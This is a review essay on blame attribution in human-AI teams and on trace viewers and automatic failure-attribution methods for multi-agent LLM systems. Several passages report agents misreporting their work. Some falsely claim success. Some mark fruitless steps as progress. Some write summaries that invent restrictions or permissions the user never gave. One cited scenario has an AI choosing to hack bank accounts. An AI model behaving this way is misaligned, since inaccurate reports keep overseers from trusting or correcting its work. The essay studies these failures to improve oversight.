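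People can test an apparent cause by changing it. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) found that people who could intervene on a causal chain identified its structure correctly more often than those who only observed it. But in an experiment by McCormack, Frosch and colleagues (2015), participants found the statistical results of interventions harder to use than patterns of timing. Rerunning a task with different instructions gives an analyst better evidence of a cause than the order of steps in the trace, but the order is easier to understand, and the rerun's result may differ by chance.

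### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, a management exercise, people create the delayed effects themselves and then misread them, whereas the tank and the virus were outside the participants' control. Four players run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they order beer from the next player up the chain, or brew it if they are the factory, and it arrives several weeks later. Unsold stock costs money, and unfilled orders cost more.

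In an experiment that John Sterman published in 1989, players supplied beer to customers who ordered four cases a week for the first few weeks and eight a week after that. The players' stocks ran down while they waited for more beer, and they kept ordering because they gave too little weight to the beer already on its way. When it all arrived, they had far too much and cut their orders sharply. Their costs averaged about ten times what they would have been with good ordering.

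Most of the players blamed the customers. When asked to sketch customer demand, they typically drew large swings, although demand had risen only once. Only the retailer could see what customers ordered, so the other players had to guess. The swings they inferred came from their own team's orders.

Sterman's experiment gives clearer evidence of misattribution than the naval one, because Sterman fixed the customers' orders in advance and the players said what they believed about them. A commander could make the same mistake by overlooking aircraft that are on their way to the enemy but have not yet changed the score. The commander may then launch more, run short two minutes later and blame the strength of the enemy's attack. Similarly, the analyst could rewrite one agent's instructions several times before seeing the result of the first rewrite, and then be unable to tell which change caused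 the new problem.

The players misunderstood how the system worked, so telling them at the end that the team had ordered too much would only partly correct the mistake. When they placed an order, they also needed to see the beer already on its way. The equivalent for the commander would be a display of which aircraft are active and how much longer each will last.

### Whom people blame in mixed teams

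The experiments on delay concern what people think caused an outcome. Other researchers have studied how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI, mostly using short written scenarios. In *A Systematic Review on Responsibility Attribution in AI Service*, Huang and Suang (2024) found mixed results across a variety of experimental designs, and no agreement among researchers on whether AI agents should count as bearers of responsibility at all.

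Parakh and Feigh cite the finding that people share credit but concentrate blame. It comes from *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (2025), in which Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso asked 321 people about decisions that a human and an AI had made together, with good or bad outcomes. Participants took the point of view of either the person involved or an observer, and overall they tended to give the AI more of the responsibility. Someone who concentrates blame after a lost naval game may settle on one adviser even when the team lost because both gave bad advice.

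*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite. In four experiments with 1,801 people, participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. One member was either the participant or a human employee, and their partner was either an AI system or another human. The scenario gave no information about which member had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all their own or the employee's).

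| Experiment | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified records | Another employee's | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2: filing error | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: excessive loans | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discrimination | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4: discrimination | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

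In every comparison, people gave the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to about 14 points and appeared for both minor and serious mistakes. It appeared even when people judged themselves, although they gave themselves less responsibility than they gave others.

These results can be consistent with those of Brailsford and colleagues, because the comparisons differ. Nyilasy and colleagues asked whether a human gets more responsibility when working with an AI than with another human, while Brailsford and colleagues compared the shares of the human and the AI within one team. A human's share can rise and still be smaller than the AI's, as in experiment 1, where participants with an AI partner gave themselves 47.8 and the AI 52.2. But in the other experiments the human received more than half, so some disagreement remains, which the type of task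 and the exact wording may explain.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, and so hold its human partner responsible for exercising judgement. In experiment 2, the human's share rose by 12.2 points on average, and perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of those points. Beliefs about the AI's mental abilities did not explain the effect. But they measured perceived autonomy without changing it, so the link could run the other way. People who hold the human responsible may conclude that the human must have had more freedom. A more convincing test would vary how much authority the AI has.

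*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which either a human or an AI tells the other to make money, and the one who receives the instruction independently decides to hack bank accounts. Participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever did the hacking. In these cases, their judgments seem to have depended more on who chose and carried out the harmful act than on whether it was a human or an AI.

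On this evidence, people would probably hold the naval commander responsible for a loss, because the commander can override both advisers and makes the final allocation. It is less clear whom they would hold responsible in the analyst's team, because the Coder calculated the wrong number, but the analyst wrote the instructions and decided to send the report.

None of these studies tested whether people blame the right party. The loan scenarios had no right answer, and participants could not examine a trace or try a correction in a later run. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that blaming the human too readily could distort what a team learns when the fault lies in the model or the wider system. A commander who takes the blame for every loss may keep changing the timing of the attack while DefenseAI goes on recommending too many aircraft at once. An analyst who does the same may keep rewriting the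 request when the WebSurfer would have opened the wrong page however it was worded.

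## Traces and layered summaries of what the agents did

To find out that the WebSurfer opened the wrong page, the analyst needs a record of the run that is short enough to search but still leads back to the text of the page. A raw log is hard to search because it lists messages, tool calls and error reports in the order the software wrote them, without showing which entries belong to the same task.

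Before building DiLLS, Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight developers about how they worked with such logs. All eight found the work mentally demanding. They read through the agents' messages, and some took notes to reconstruct the plan. One developer often had to work out by hand whether the agents had done what they planned, because the logs did not record this. Related steps could also be far apart, with one at the beginning of the run and a very similar one in the middle.

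### From a log to a searchable trace

Software can do much of this work. It first parses the log, splitting it into steps and recording the same details about each. XAgen does this by matching patterns in the text that the agents' software prints. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a viewer for programming agents that records each step's action, output and time, and the state of the work before and after it. VibeTrace sorts the steps into 12 kinds, such as reading a file or running a command.

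The next task is to group the steps by purpose. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this using markers that a data-analysis agent writes in its log whenever it finishes a stage, such as cleaning the data. The tool splits the log at these markers and describes each piece at five levels of detail, from an overview down to the code. If the agent marks the cleaning as finished too early, the rest of the cleaning will appear under the wrong heading.

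A tool can then mark where the work advanced and where it stalled. Some stalls produce an error message, which VibeTrace shows in red. But a search that returns pages without the needed information produces no error, so detecting that stall requires judging whether the step brought the team closer to its goal. DiLLS gets this judgement from the agents.

Each summary also needs a link to the text it describes. In VibeTrace, clicking a step opens the matching part of the conversation, and MUSE connects its descriptions to the underlying code and log entries. Without such links, a reader who doubts a summary has to search the whole log.

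### The three layers of DiLLS

Sheng and colleagues took the layers of DiLLS from Activity Theory, a framework that divides human work into activities, actions and operations. Organising a volunteer event is an activity, coordinating the volunteers is one of its actions, and sending an email is an operation. For a team of agents, the activity is answering the user's request, an action is one item in the Orchestrator's plan, and an operation is a single step in the trace, such as opening a web page.

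DiLLS gets much of its information by prompting the agents to report their plan, the status of each action and whether each operation made progress. It also uses a language model to summarise individual operations. This approach works best in teams with an Orchestrator that keeps a plan. Without an Orchestrator, the software would have to infer the plan from the agents' separate actions.

The top layer, the Activity View, is a table of the plans the team tried. Each row is an action, with its status (completed, failed or not started), the agents that worked on it and a series of progress markers. DiLLS joins neighbouring markers of the same kind and gives them a short summary, so ten fruitless searches in a row appear as one stall. When the Orchestrator abandons a plan, a warning icon appears between the old plan and the new one. Hovering over it shows the Orchestrator's reasons for the change.

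Clicking a group of markers opens the Action View, which lists the operations in order, with the Orchestrator's instructions, the type of operation each agent carried out and a summary of the result. Clicking an entry opens the Operation View, which contains the log text and links to any web pages. Users can also filter the entries by agent or keyword, for example to see everything the WebSurfer did.

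In DiLLS, the analyst's run might look like this:

| Layer | What the analyst would see |
|---|---|
| Activity | Find last year's prices: completed. Calculate the increase: completed. Write the report: completed. |
| Action | WebSurfer searched for the competitor's prices, opened a page and read a price table. All three operations made progress. |
| Operation | The log entry for each operation, with a link to the page, where the analyst can see that the figures are for the wrong year |

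The top two layers contain no warning because no agent detected the mistake. If the WebSurfer had instead failed to find any prices, the stall would be obvious in the first row. This kind of display is therefore likely to be more useful when the team got stuck than when it made a mistake that no agent detected.

### Did DiLLS help people find failures?

Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS with 12 people who had developed teams of language-model agents, mostly for research. They ran Magentic-One on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and chose four runs that ended in a wrong answer. In one, the agents had to find a 2001 article and work out how many more questions in its first table were about dogs than about owners. Each developer had 20 minutes to examine one run with DiLLS and another 20 to examine a different run with a plain chronological log. Three developers examined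 each run with DiLLS, and three others examined it with the log.

| Measure | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per developer | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Share of failures found by all three developers | 20% | 58% |
| Share of failures found by only one | 50% | 17% |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |

The differences in reported failures and confidence were statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with finding impractical plans and planned actions that the team had skipped. A developer has to compare the plan with what happened to find either kind of failure, and one participant complained that this took constant scrolling in the plain log.

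Sheng and colleagues counted the failures that developers reported, but had no list of known failures to check the reports against. They asked for evidence and a proposed repair, but nobody tested the repairs. A developer who listed four harmless detours would therefore score higher than one who found only the decisive error. The higher confidence is also hard to interpret, because it is an improvement only if the diagnoses were right.

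The agreement percentages probably refer to types of failure, such as bad planning, rather than individual failures. They fit totals of 12 combinations of run and failure type with DiLLS and 10 with the plain log, but not the totals of about 44 and 27 reports that the averages imply. If so, two developers would count as agreeing that a run contained bad planning even if they criticised different plans. Developers who read the same summary may also agree because they all accepted the same mistake in it.

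Four participants said that DiLLS helped them notice kinds of failure they had previously overlooked. One had never realised that agents could skip a planned task. Someone who learns this might well look for skipped tasks in plain logs too, but the study did not test whether using DiLLS made participants better at diagnosing new failures without it.

### Studies that scored the answers

To test VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues took ten traces from real programming sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, asking what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people each answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with plain logs. With VibeTrace they got 95% right and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the logs.

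This is better evidence that a structured trace helps people find information quickly than a count of reported failures would be. But the task still differs from the analyst's, because choosing an answer from a list is easier than forming a diagnosis, and some of the questions were not about causes.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports larger gains. With raw traces, ten software developers identified the root cause 42% of the time and ten people in non-technical jobs 18% of the time. With a flow diagram, a written explanation and suggested repairs, the figures were 89% and 76%. But each person saw only one failure in each format, and the explanation named the root cause, so the result is little evidence of whether the diagram helped. The paper also contradicts itself, attributing 43.8% of the failures to planning in one place but listing only one planning failure in its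 table of 32.

Chen and colleagues timed fifteen people on data-analysis tasks, each in one of three conditions. Those who used MUSE took 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% less than those in the other two conditions, and felt more confident in their results. Besides summarising the log, MUSE warns users about suspicious steps and suggests repairs, so its layered summaries may not be what saved the time.

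### XAgen's flowchart, feedback panel and rings

Wang and colleagues designed XAgen for a broader group of users, including people with little experience of AI. The tool reads the configuration files of a team built in CrewAI, a framework for setting up agents, and draws a flowchart of the team's agents, tasks and tools. Each part lights up when its log entry arrives, and users can play back earlier runs. A panel beside the chart shows each agent's instructions, tool calls and stated reasons.

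The current design supports linear workflows, in which each task follows the last, but not yet loops or parallel tasks. Magentic-One's Orchestrator can revise its plan and call the same agent repeatedly, so its runs would not fit such a chart well. People may also see a sequence of boxes and wrongly assume that each task depends on the one before it.

In XAgen's feedback panel, users can comment on the output of any task, edit the agents' instructions and run the team again. Their comments also go to a language model judge, which compares each output with the task's requirements and answers yes (scored as 1), no (0) or unsure (0.5). A ring around the task shows the moving average of these scores over past runs. If the average covers four runs with the answers yes, yes, unsure and no, the ring shows (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

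The rings can show that a task often fails, which a trace of one run cannot. But a task that succeeds half the time has the same ring as one where the judge is always unsure. The average also changes gradually, so a task can still look unreliable for several runs after it is fixed.

A more serious limitation is that the judge is given the task description, the expected output, the user's comments and the agent's answer, but not the trace. Even a judge that always graded outputs correctly might not be able to tell whether an agent had made a mistake or received bad input. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent summarises a text but leaves out essential context, which makes the output of the later rewriting and formatting agents incoherent. The judge might well pass the summary, which reads smoothly, and fail the later outputs, so the rings would point the user to the wrong agents.

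Eight of the researchers' colleagues tried XAgen on two deliberately faulty workflows, one for designing a web page and one for writing part of an academic paper. They rated it higher than a combination of raw logs and a commercial dashboard for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best and found the feedback panel least useful, partly because 20-minute sessions left little time to try changes. The later version of the paper, from March 2026, still reports only ratings. Wang and colleagues plan to measure how quickly people find errors and how accurately they correct them, but there is no direct evidence yet that XAgen helps people identify the right cause.

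### What a full record reveals: the X-ray experiments

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message from three sessions in which one scientist and a team of agents studied films of nanoparticles. A Team Lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents. One operated the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next, and one plotted the results. The sessions lasted more than 50 hours and produced 4,794 messages.

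Language models then audited the record. They picked out every correction, meaning a message that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. For each one, they looked for the participant who had introduced the error and the participant who later reported fixing it. A link between messages counted only if at least two of three separate checks by the model confirmed it. Added together, the three sessions contained 392 corrections:

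| Participant | Introduced the error | Noticed it | Reported the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Team Lead | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |
| Nobody credited | 36 | 0 | 247 |

The last number is large mainly because 146 of the errors were mistaken beliefs that needed no repair, and the audit did not count another 89 fixes that appeared in the same message as the correction. The remaining 12 errors had no fix reported in any message.

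The first column shows that the Team Lead introduced more errors than any other member of the team, but it also wrote about 70% of the messages. It introduced roughly one error for every 18 messages, while the specialists introduced one for every four or five. This comparison is rough, since many of the Team Lead's messages were routine status reports that offered little opportunity for error.

About 63% of the corrections involved more than one participant, and a single participant introduced, noticed and fixed the error in only 9%. A trace that records only the agent at fault leaves out who could have noticed the problem. The scientist wrote 17% of the messages and noticed 15% of the errors, often by seeing from plots that a result made no physical sense.

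In one case, the scientist asked for the measuring positions to be as little as 0.01 mm apart. The Team Lead confirmed the setting, but the program that chose the positions kept them on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist saw this in a plot of the measured positions, and the specialist responsible for choosing the positions corrected the program. An accurate summary of the messages could have reported the Team Lead's confirmation and given a reader no reason to look further.

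The second session suggests that summaries can also cause errors within a team. The Team Lead had a smaller context window (the amount of text it could take in at once) than in the other sessions, so the software replaced its older messages with a summary 21 times, compared with once or twice in each of the others. The specialists caught 59% of the Team Lead's errors in that session, compared with 30% in the first and 25% in the third, and many of their corrections concerned statements about their own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the repeated summarising may explain this, although the sessions also differed in other ways.

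An audit of this kind finds only errors that somebody noticed and mentioned in a message. Its labels are also uncertain. Two language models from another company checked every correction from start to finish and confirmed 84% and 79% of them. A person checked 21 corrections and confirmed 18. The sessions involved only one scientist and one instrument. Luthra and colleagues did not test whether reading the audit helps anyone diagnose a later failure.

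### How a summary can hide the cause

A summary can be true and still omit the detail that explains a failure. "WebSurfer found the competitor's prices" accurately describes step 6 in the analyst's run but leaves out the year. The model writes the summary before anyone knows what went wrong, so it may omit a date or a unit as a minor detail.

Condensing more material at once may also lead to more mistakes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three systems that search the web and write reports. When their agents condensed one document at a time, between 0.9% and 14.9% of the results contained mistakes, depending on the system. One system also summarised all the documents from a search at once, and 62.0% of those summaries contained mistakes. That figure comes from a single system's summaries of web documents, not of agents' logs, but it is a reason to be wary of the top layer of a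 trace viewer, where one sentence may cover dozens of steps.

A summary can also include things that never happened. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied the summaries that agents write so they can continue working after they run out of context. Of the readable summaries, 1.2% to 2.4% contained a restriction with no basis in the record, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained a permission with no basis. The true rates may be higher, because the study checked only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged. Someone reading such a summary could conclude that the user had forbidden an action when the agent had invented the restriction.

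Errors are hardest to catch when the summary's writer makes the same mistake as the agents. In the DiLLS study, one developer saw that under a revised plan the agents had again found the right article but had not extracted the information they needed. The agents had marked this as progress. The details suggested that they had judged their progress without considering everything they had learned under the earlier plan. The display reproduced this mistake, and the developer discovered it only by comparing the two plans.

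An agent's final report can be wrong in the same way. *MCAIR* (2026) uses the term "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness" for cases in which an agent fails at a task but reports success. A tool that takes the status of each action from such reports will show a failed action as completed. Using a different language model to write the summary may help, but only if the log contains the evidence, such as the text of the page that the WebSurfer opened.

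Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, who were wary of summaries written by agents because these often described what an agent claimed to have done without checkable evidence. VibeTrace therefore builds its chart from recorded actions and marks failed ones in red. Users don't have to rely on the agents' accounts, but the red marks draw attention to symptoms rather than causes. In one run, a user found three red marks. The first was for a search tool's usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two were for attempts to save results, which failed because nobody had given the agent permission to write files. The missing permission had no mark of its own, and the user learned of it from the agent's closing summary, which in this case was correct.

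## Automatic suggestions of the agent and step at fault

Even with a well-organised trace, the analyst must still decide which step caused the failure. In automatic failure attribution, a program, usually a language model, suggests the agent and step at fault. For the analyst's failed report, the ideal output would be "WebSurfer, step 6". The best programs now name the right agent in most runs, but on long runs they name the wrong step more often than not. Whether they help people therefore depends largely on what people do with wrong suggestions.

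### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the task and the whole trace and names the agent and step at fault in a single answer. In the step-by-step method, the model receives the trace one step at a time and checks each new step for a mistake, stopping at the first mistake it finds. In binary search, the model judges which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

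For the analyst's 40-step run, the all-at-once method needs one question and binary search needs five or six. The step-by-step method needs six if the model flags the wrong year when the WebSurfer opens the page, and up to 40 if it does not. With the all-at-once method, the model has to find one detail in a long text. With the step-by-step method, it has to judge the WebSurfer's page before seeing the consequences, and a harmless slip at step 2 would end the search too early. In binary search, a wrong first answer permanently rules out the right step.

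With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, all-at-once reading was best at naming the agent, and step-by-step reading was usually best at naming the step. Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods. The model read the whole trace to pick an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. On long runs, this found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone, but the model had to process 1.7 times as much text.

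The ranking of the methods depends on the test. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a different set of failures, where all-at-once reading also identified the step at fault more often (28% against 17%).

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues turned their 184 labelled failures into Who&When, a benchmark for scoring such methods. The failures come from 127 teams of agents. A program assembled a new team for each of 126 questions, and those runs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs, most of them much longer, come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. All the tasks are questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark, AssistantBench.

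Three experts labelled the runs in three rounds. First, each expert labelled a third of the runs alone. They then settled the doubtful cases by discussion, not by majority vote. In the last round, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed inconsistencies and relabelled runs where necessary.

The labels are supposed to mark the decisive error in each run. But as Liao, Zhai and colleagues note in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they are based on expert judgement, not on rerunning the team with the error corrected. Only one expert labelled each run at first, so we can't tell from the benchmark how often independent experts would have agreed on the labels that seemed certain.

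Chen and colleagues measured how well experts agreed when labeling their set of failures. Before any discussion, agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A program's answer could therefore differ from a label and still be defensible, particularly about the step.

Programs are usually scored on agent accuracy and step accuracy, the percentages of runs in which they name the labelled agent and the labelled step. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues obtained at best 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps. On short runs, all-at-once reading found the right step less often than random guessing. On runs of more than 90 steps, all three methods had a step accuracy close to zero.

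### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly with Who&When traces. On the long Magentic-One runs, Anthropic's Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of cases and the right step in 36%. The older Opus 4.8 scored 79% for agents and 39% for steps. On the short runs, Opus 5 scored 67% for agents and 51% for steps.

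The scores for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so Zheng and colleagues apparently tested the models on 28 of the 58 runs. If so, Opus 5 found the right step in 10 runs and Opus 4.8 in 11, which is no real difference. With so few runs, the true rate for Opus 5 could plausibly be from about 20% to 55%.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because each agent acts many times. If a model picks the WebSurfer's action at step 30 when the labeled error is its action at step 6, the model still gets credit for the right agent. The WebSurfer also made more of the decisive errors than any other agent in the Magentic-One runs, so always naming it would do better than chance. An analyst who knows which agent failed has less to search, but may still have a dozen web pages to check.

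A suggestion that is a few steps off can also be useful. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o named the exact step in about 4% of the long runs when it read each run all at once, but came within five steps of it in 43%. The 43% is less impressive than it seems, because five steps either way covers most of a 15-step run.

Several research groups have built more elaborate procedures around a model, many of which try to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on. In *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the model first describes how the task ought to be done, before it sees the agents' intermediate steps, so that it does not adopt their mistaken assumptions. It then picks out suspicious steps and classifies the links between them. One step may build on another, correct it, repeat it or introduce a new error. The procedure discards steps whose effects never reach the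 final answer. For up to three remaining candidates, the model judges whether correcting the step would have produced the right answer. In the analyst's run, the procedure should discard the Coder's calculation because it builds on an earlier error, leaving the WebSurfer's page as a candidate.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the wrong answer and works backwards through the information that went into it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat a fruitless action. Without this search, its step accuracy on short runs fell from 50% to 33%.

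*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on the points where one agent uses information from an earlier step. In one example, a program correctly finds that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent reads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the answer. A map of which step used which information would connect the two steps but would not show where the error began, so BLADE also uses a model to judge whether each agent used its source faithfully.

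*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activity, rather than a written answer, to find the step at fault. It feeds the trace to the model, records the activity at each step, and trains a smaller network to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the cause. The training set contained 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones.

| Method | Right step, long runs | Right step, short runs |
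|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 9% | 15% |
| FALAT | 29% | 46% |
| BLADE | 31% | 54% |
| EMFA | 33% | 50% |
| ReCast | 33% | 45% |
| Opus 5, prompted directly | 36% | 51% |
| Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 39% | 46% |

On the 58 long runs, the scores of BLADE, EMFA and ReCast differ by only about one run, so their order means little. None of the specialised methods clearly beats a strong model with a plain prompt, although the Opus models were apparently tested on only about half of the runs. The specialised procedures may still help. EMFA used GPT-4o, which found only about 5% of the right steps on long runs when Liao and colleagues had it read each trace all at once. It is unclear how much the same procedure would improve a model like Opus 5.

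Models may hold more information about a failure than their answers contain. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models. When prompted with either of two basic methods, one model with 7 billion parameters found none of the steps at fault in the long runs, but the classifier found 29% of them. However, the classifier was trained on other labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned where errors tend to occur in that benchmark. A company's own agents might fail in other places.

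The much higher scores come mostly from tests on errors that researchers planted. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, contains runs with such errors. BLADE found the right step in 81% of its Magentic-One runs, compared with 31% of natural failures of the same system. ReCast reached 91% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from it. Planted errors may stand out more than natural ones, and many of the planted runs are short. Guo and colleagues also found that data stored with the runs revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One cases. They removed this data before testing, but a program that could read it could identify the step without diagnosing the failure. Accuracy on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will work on real failures.

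### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When records what each agent produced but generally not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from this record. If a trace of the analyst's failed run omits the Orchestrator's instruction, for example, a developer can't tell whether the Orchestrator asked for the wrong year or the WebSurfer made the mistake after being asked for the right one.

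Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of records from 220 failed runs that includes the agents' inputs, their tools and settings, and the design of the system. They had a program search each record and name the cause of the failure, first with the full record and then with parts removed.

| What the program could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without settings and design | 57% | 23% |
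| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The full trace raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%. The paper's headline figure of 76% is the relative gain. Letting the program also rerun parts of the failed run to test its own suggestions raised step accuracy to 33%. Saving the inputs is therefore an easy improvement for anyone who runs such a team, and it also helps people who read the trace.

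TraceElephant also assigns some failures differently. If one agent makes a mistake and a later agent whose job is to catch it misses it, TraceElephant labels the later agent as at fault, because the team could still have recovered until then. Under this rule, a program that correctly finds where the false information entered the run would be marked wrong. A company with a checking agent may prefer this rule because it identifies where the safeguard failed, but the interface should show users which rule it applies.

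*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that accuracy depends on both the model and how the tool represents and moves through the trace. Engineers rarely debug a complex system by reading its raw log from beginning to end, and a model may also be less accurate when it reads a trace that way.

An interface can also make up for some of a program's errors by showing more than one candidate. On one part of TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the right step first in 36% of runs but among its top five in 78%. A user shown all five would still have to work out which, if any, was right.

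### Locations and hypotheses

These scores all measure agreement with experts' labels, so they do not show whether seeing a suggestion makes a person more likely to repair the team. Research on ordinary software gives some reason to doubt that it does.

For decades, researchers have built tools that point programmers to the lines of code most likely to contain a fault. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso had programmers work on two debugging tasks, with and without a tool that ranked lines by how suspicious they were. The tool did not consistently help. It relied on programmers recognising a fault when they saw the faulty line, and they often did not.

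In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) compared suggestions of where a fault is with suggestions of what caused it. They asked 20 developers from a graduate course, many of whom also had full-time programming jobs, to repair three small web programs each: one without help, one with two suspect locations in the code, and one with two hypotheses about the cause. In each pair, the first suggestion was wrong and the second was right.

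One program failed to reveal a hidden part of a web page because its code treated a list of page elements as a single element. The correct hypothesis was that the developer might be using the wrong command, or misusing the command for finding elements. The suggested check included a reminder that this command returns a list. The hypotheses did not include a location in the code.

| Aid | Programs repaired |
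|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two suspect locations | 13 of 20 |
| Two hypotheses | 16 of 20 |

In Alaboudi and LaToza's study, developers succeeded 80% of the time with hypotheses and 55% of the time without help. This is a large benefit, but an uncertain one, because it comes from a difference of five repairs. Alaboudi and LaToza report that hypotheses made developers six times more likely to succeed, but this figure is an odds ratio (6.24, p = .04), from a model that adjusts for experience, technical knowledge and the difficulty of each program. Odds compare successes with failures, so they exaggerate the difference when success is common.

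The locations had no detectable effect on repairs (p = .67) or on whether developers worked out the cause. By the end, 60% of those with locations had written down a correct hypothesis, compared with 75% of those with no help. Some developers said the locations narrowed their search but did not show what was wrong. One had "no clue" on some tasks and wanted more than a line number.

The programs were only 36 to 45 lines long, so knowing a fault's location could save little searching. Alaboudi and LaToza accept that locations might help more in larger programs, and a trace of 130 steps is more like a large program. Knowing that the trouble started at step 6 could save the analyst an hour of reading. But an analyst who opens step 6 and sees a reasonable-looking table of prices may move on. With a hint such as "the figures may be for the wrong year; check the heading of the table", they would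 know what to look for.

The experiment also shows that people can use suggestions that are wrong half the time, at least when each comes with a quick test. A developer who tried the wrong hypothesis first could rule it out and turn to the other. People can't do this with an interface that shows one suspect step and no way to check it.

### What wrong suggestions cost

Whether automatic suggestions help an analyst can depend on how often the analyst rejects the wrong ones. Suppose an analyst working alone finds the right step in half of all failures, and then starts using a program whose suggestions are right 36% of the time. The analyst accepts 90% of the correct suggestions, and after rejecting a suggestion, searches alone and succeeds half the time. The analyst would find the right step in about 66% of failures if they rejected every wrong suggestion, but in only about 34% if they accepted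 every wrong suggestion.

Out of 100 failures, the program is right in 36. The analyst accepts about 32 of these suggestions and finds the right step alone in about 2 of the other 4, which makes 34 correct diagnoses. The program is wrong in the other 64 failures. If the analyst rejects half of these suggestions and investigates those 32 failures alone, this adds 16 correct diagnoses. The total is about 50, the same as without the program. If the analyst rejects only a tenth of the wrong suggestions, the total is about 37, which is much worse than working alone.

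In general, the share of correct diagnoses is

P = ah + a(1 − h)u + (1 − a)ru,

where a is the program's accuracy, h is the share of correct suggestions that the person accepts, r is the share of wrong suggestions that the person rejects, and u is the person's success rate alone. With the numbers above, P = 0.342 + 0.32r. The analyst gains from the program only by rejecting more than about 49% of its wrong suggestions. An analyst who rejected 90% of them would reach 63%.

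The same analyst would do far better with a program that names only the agent. If the program is right 82% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, the analyst names the right agent in 79% of failures, even when rejecting only a tenth of the wrong suggestions. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because people are likely to be better at naming the agent without help than at naming the step. Still, an interface could reasonably show the suggested agent with some confidence and the suggested step as one of several possibilities.

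All these numbers except the accuracy figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out two things. First, failures that the program misdiagnoses may also be hard for people, so the analyst might succeed less than half the time after rejecting a wrong suggestion. Second, a good suggestion saves time even when the analyst would have found the step eventually. If an analyst can test five suggestions in the time one unaided search takes, a program that is usually wrong might still help.

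### Showing the suggestion before or after the person's own judgement

People reject wrong advice much more often in some settings than in others. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence of automation bias in aviation, medicine and other fields. In one study, prescribing errors rose by 57% when a computer system wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. In Catalonia, officials who use a program to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk do reoffend. But in another experiment, people who had already made their own predictions about reoffending, and who knew that the computer was right only 68% of the time, seldom changed their predictions after seeing its estimate.

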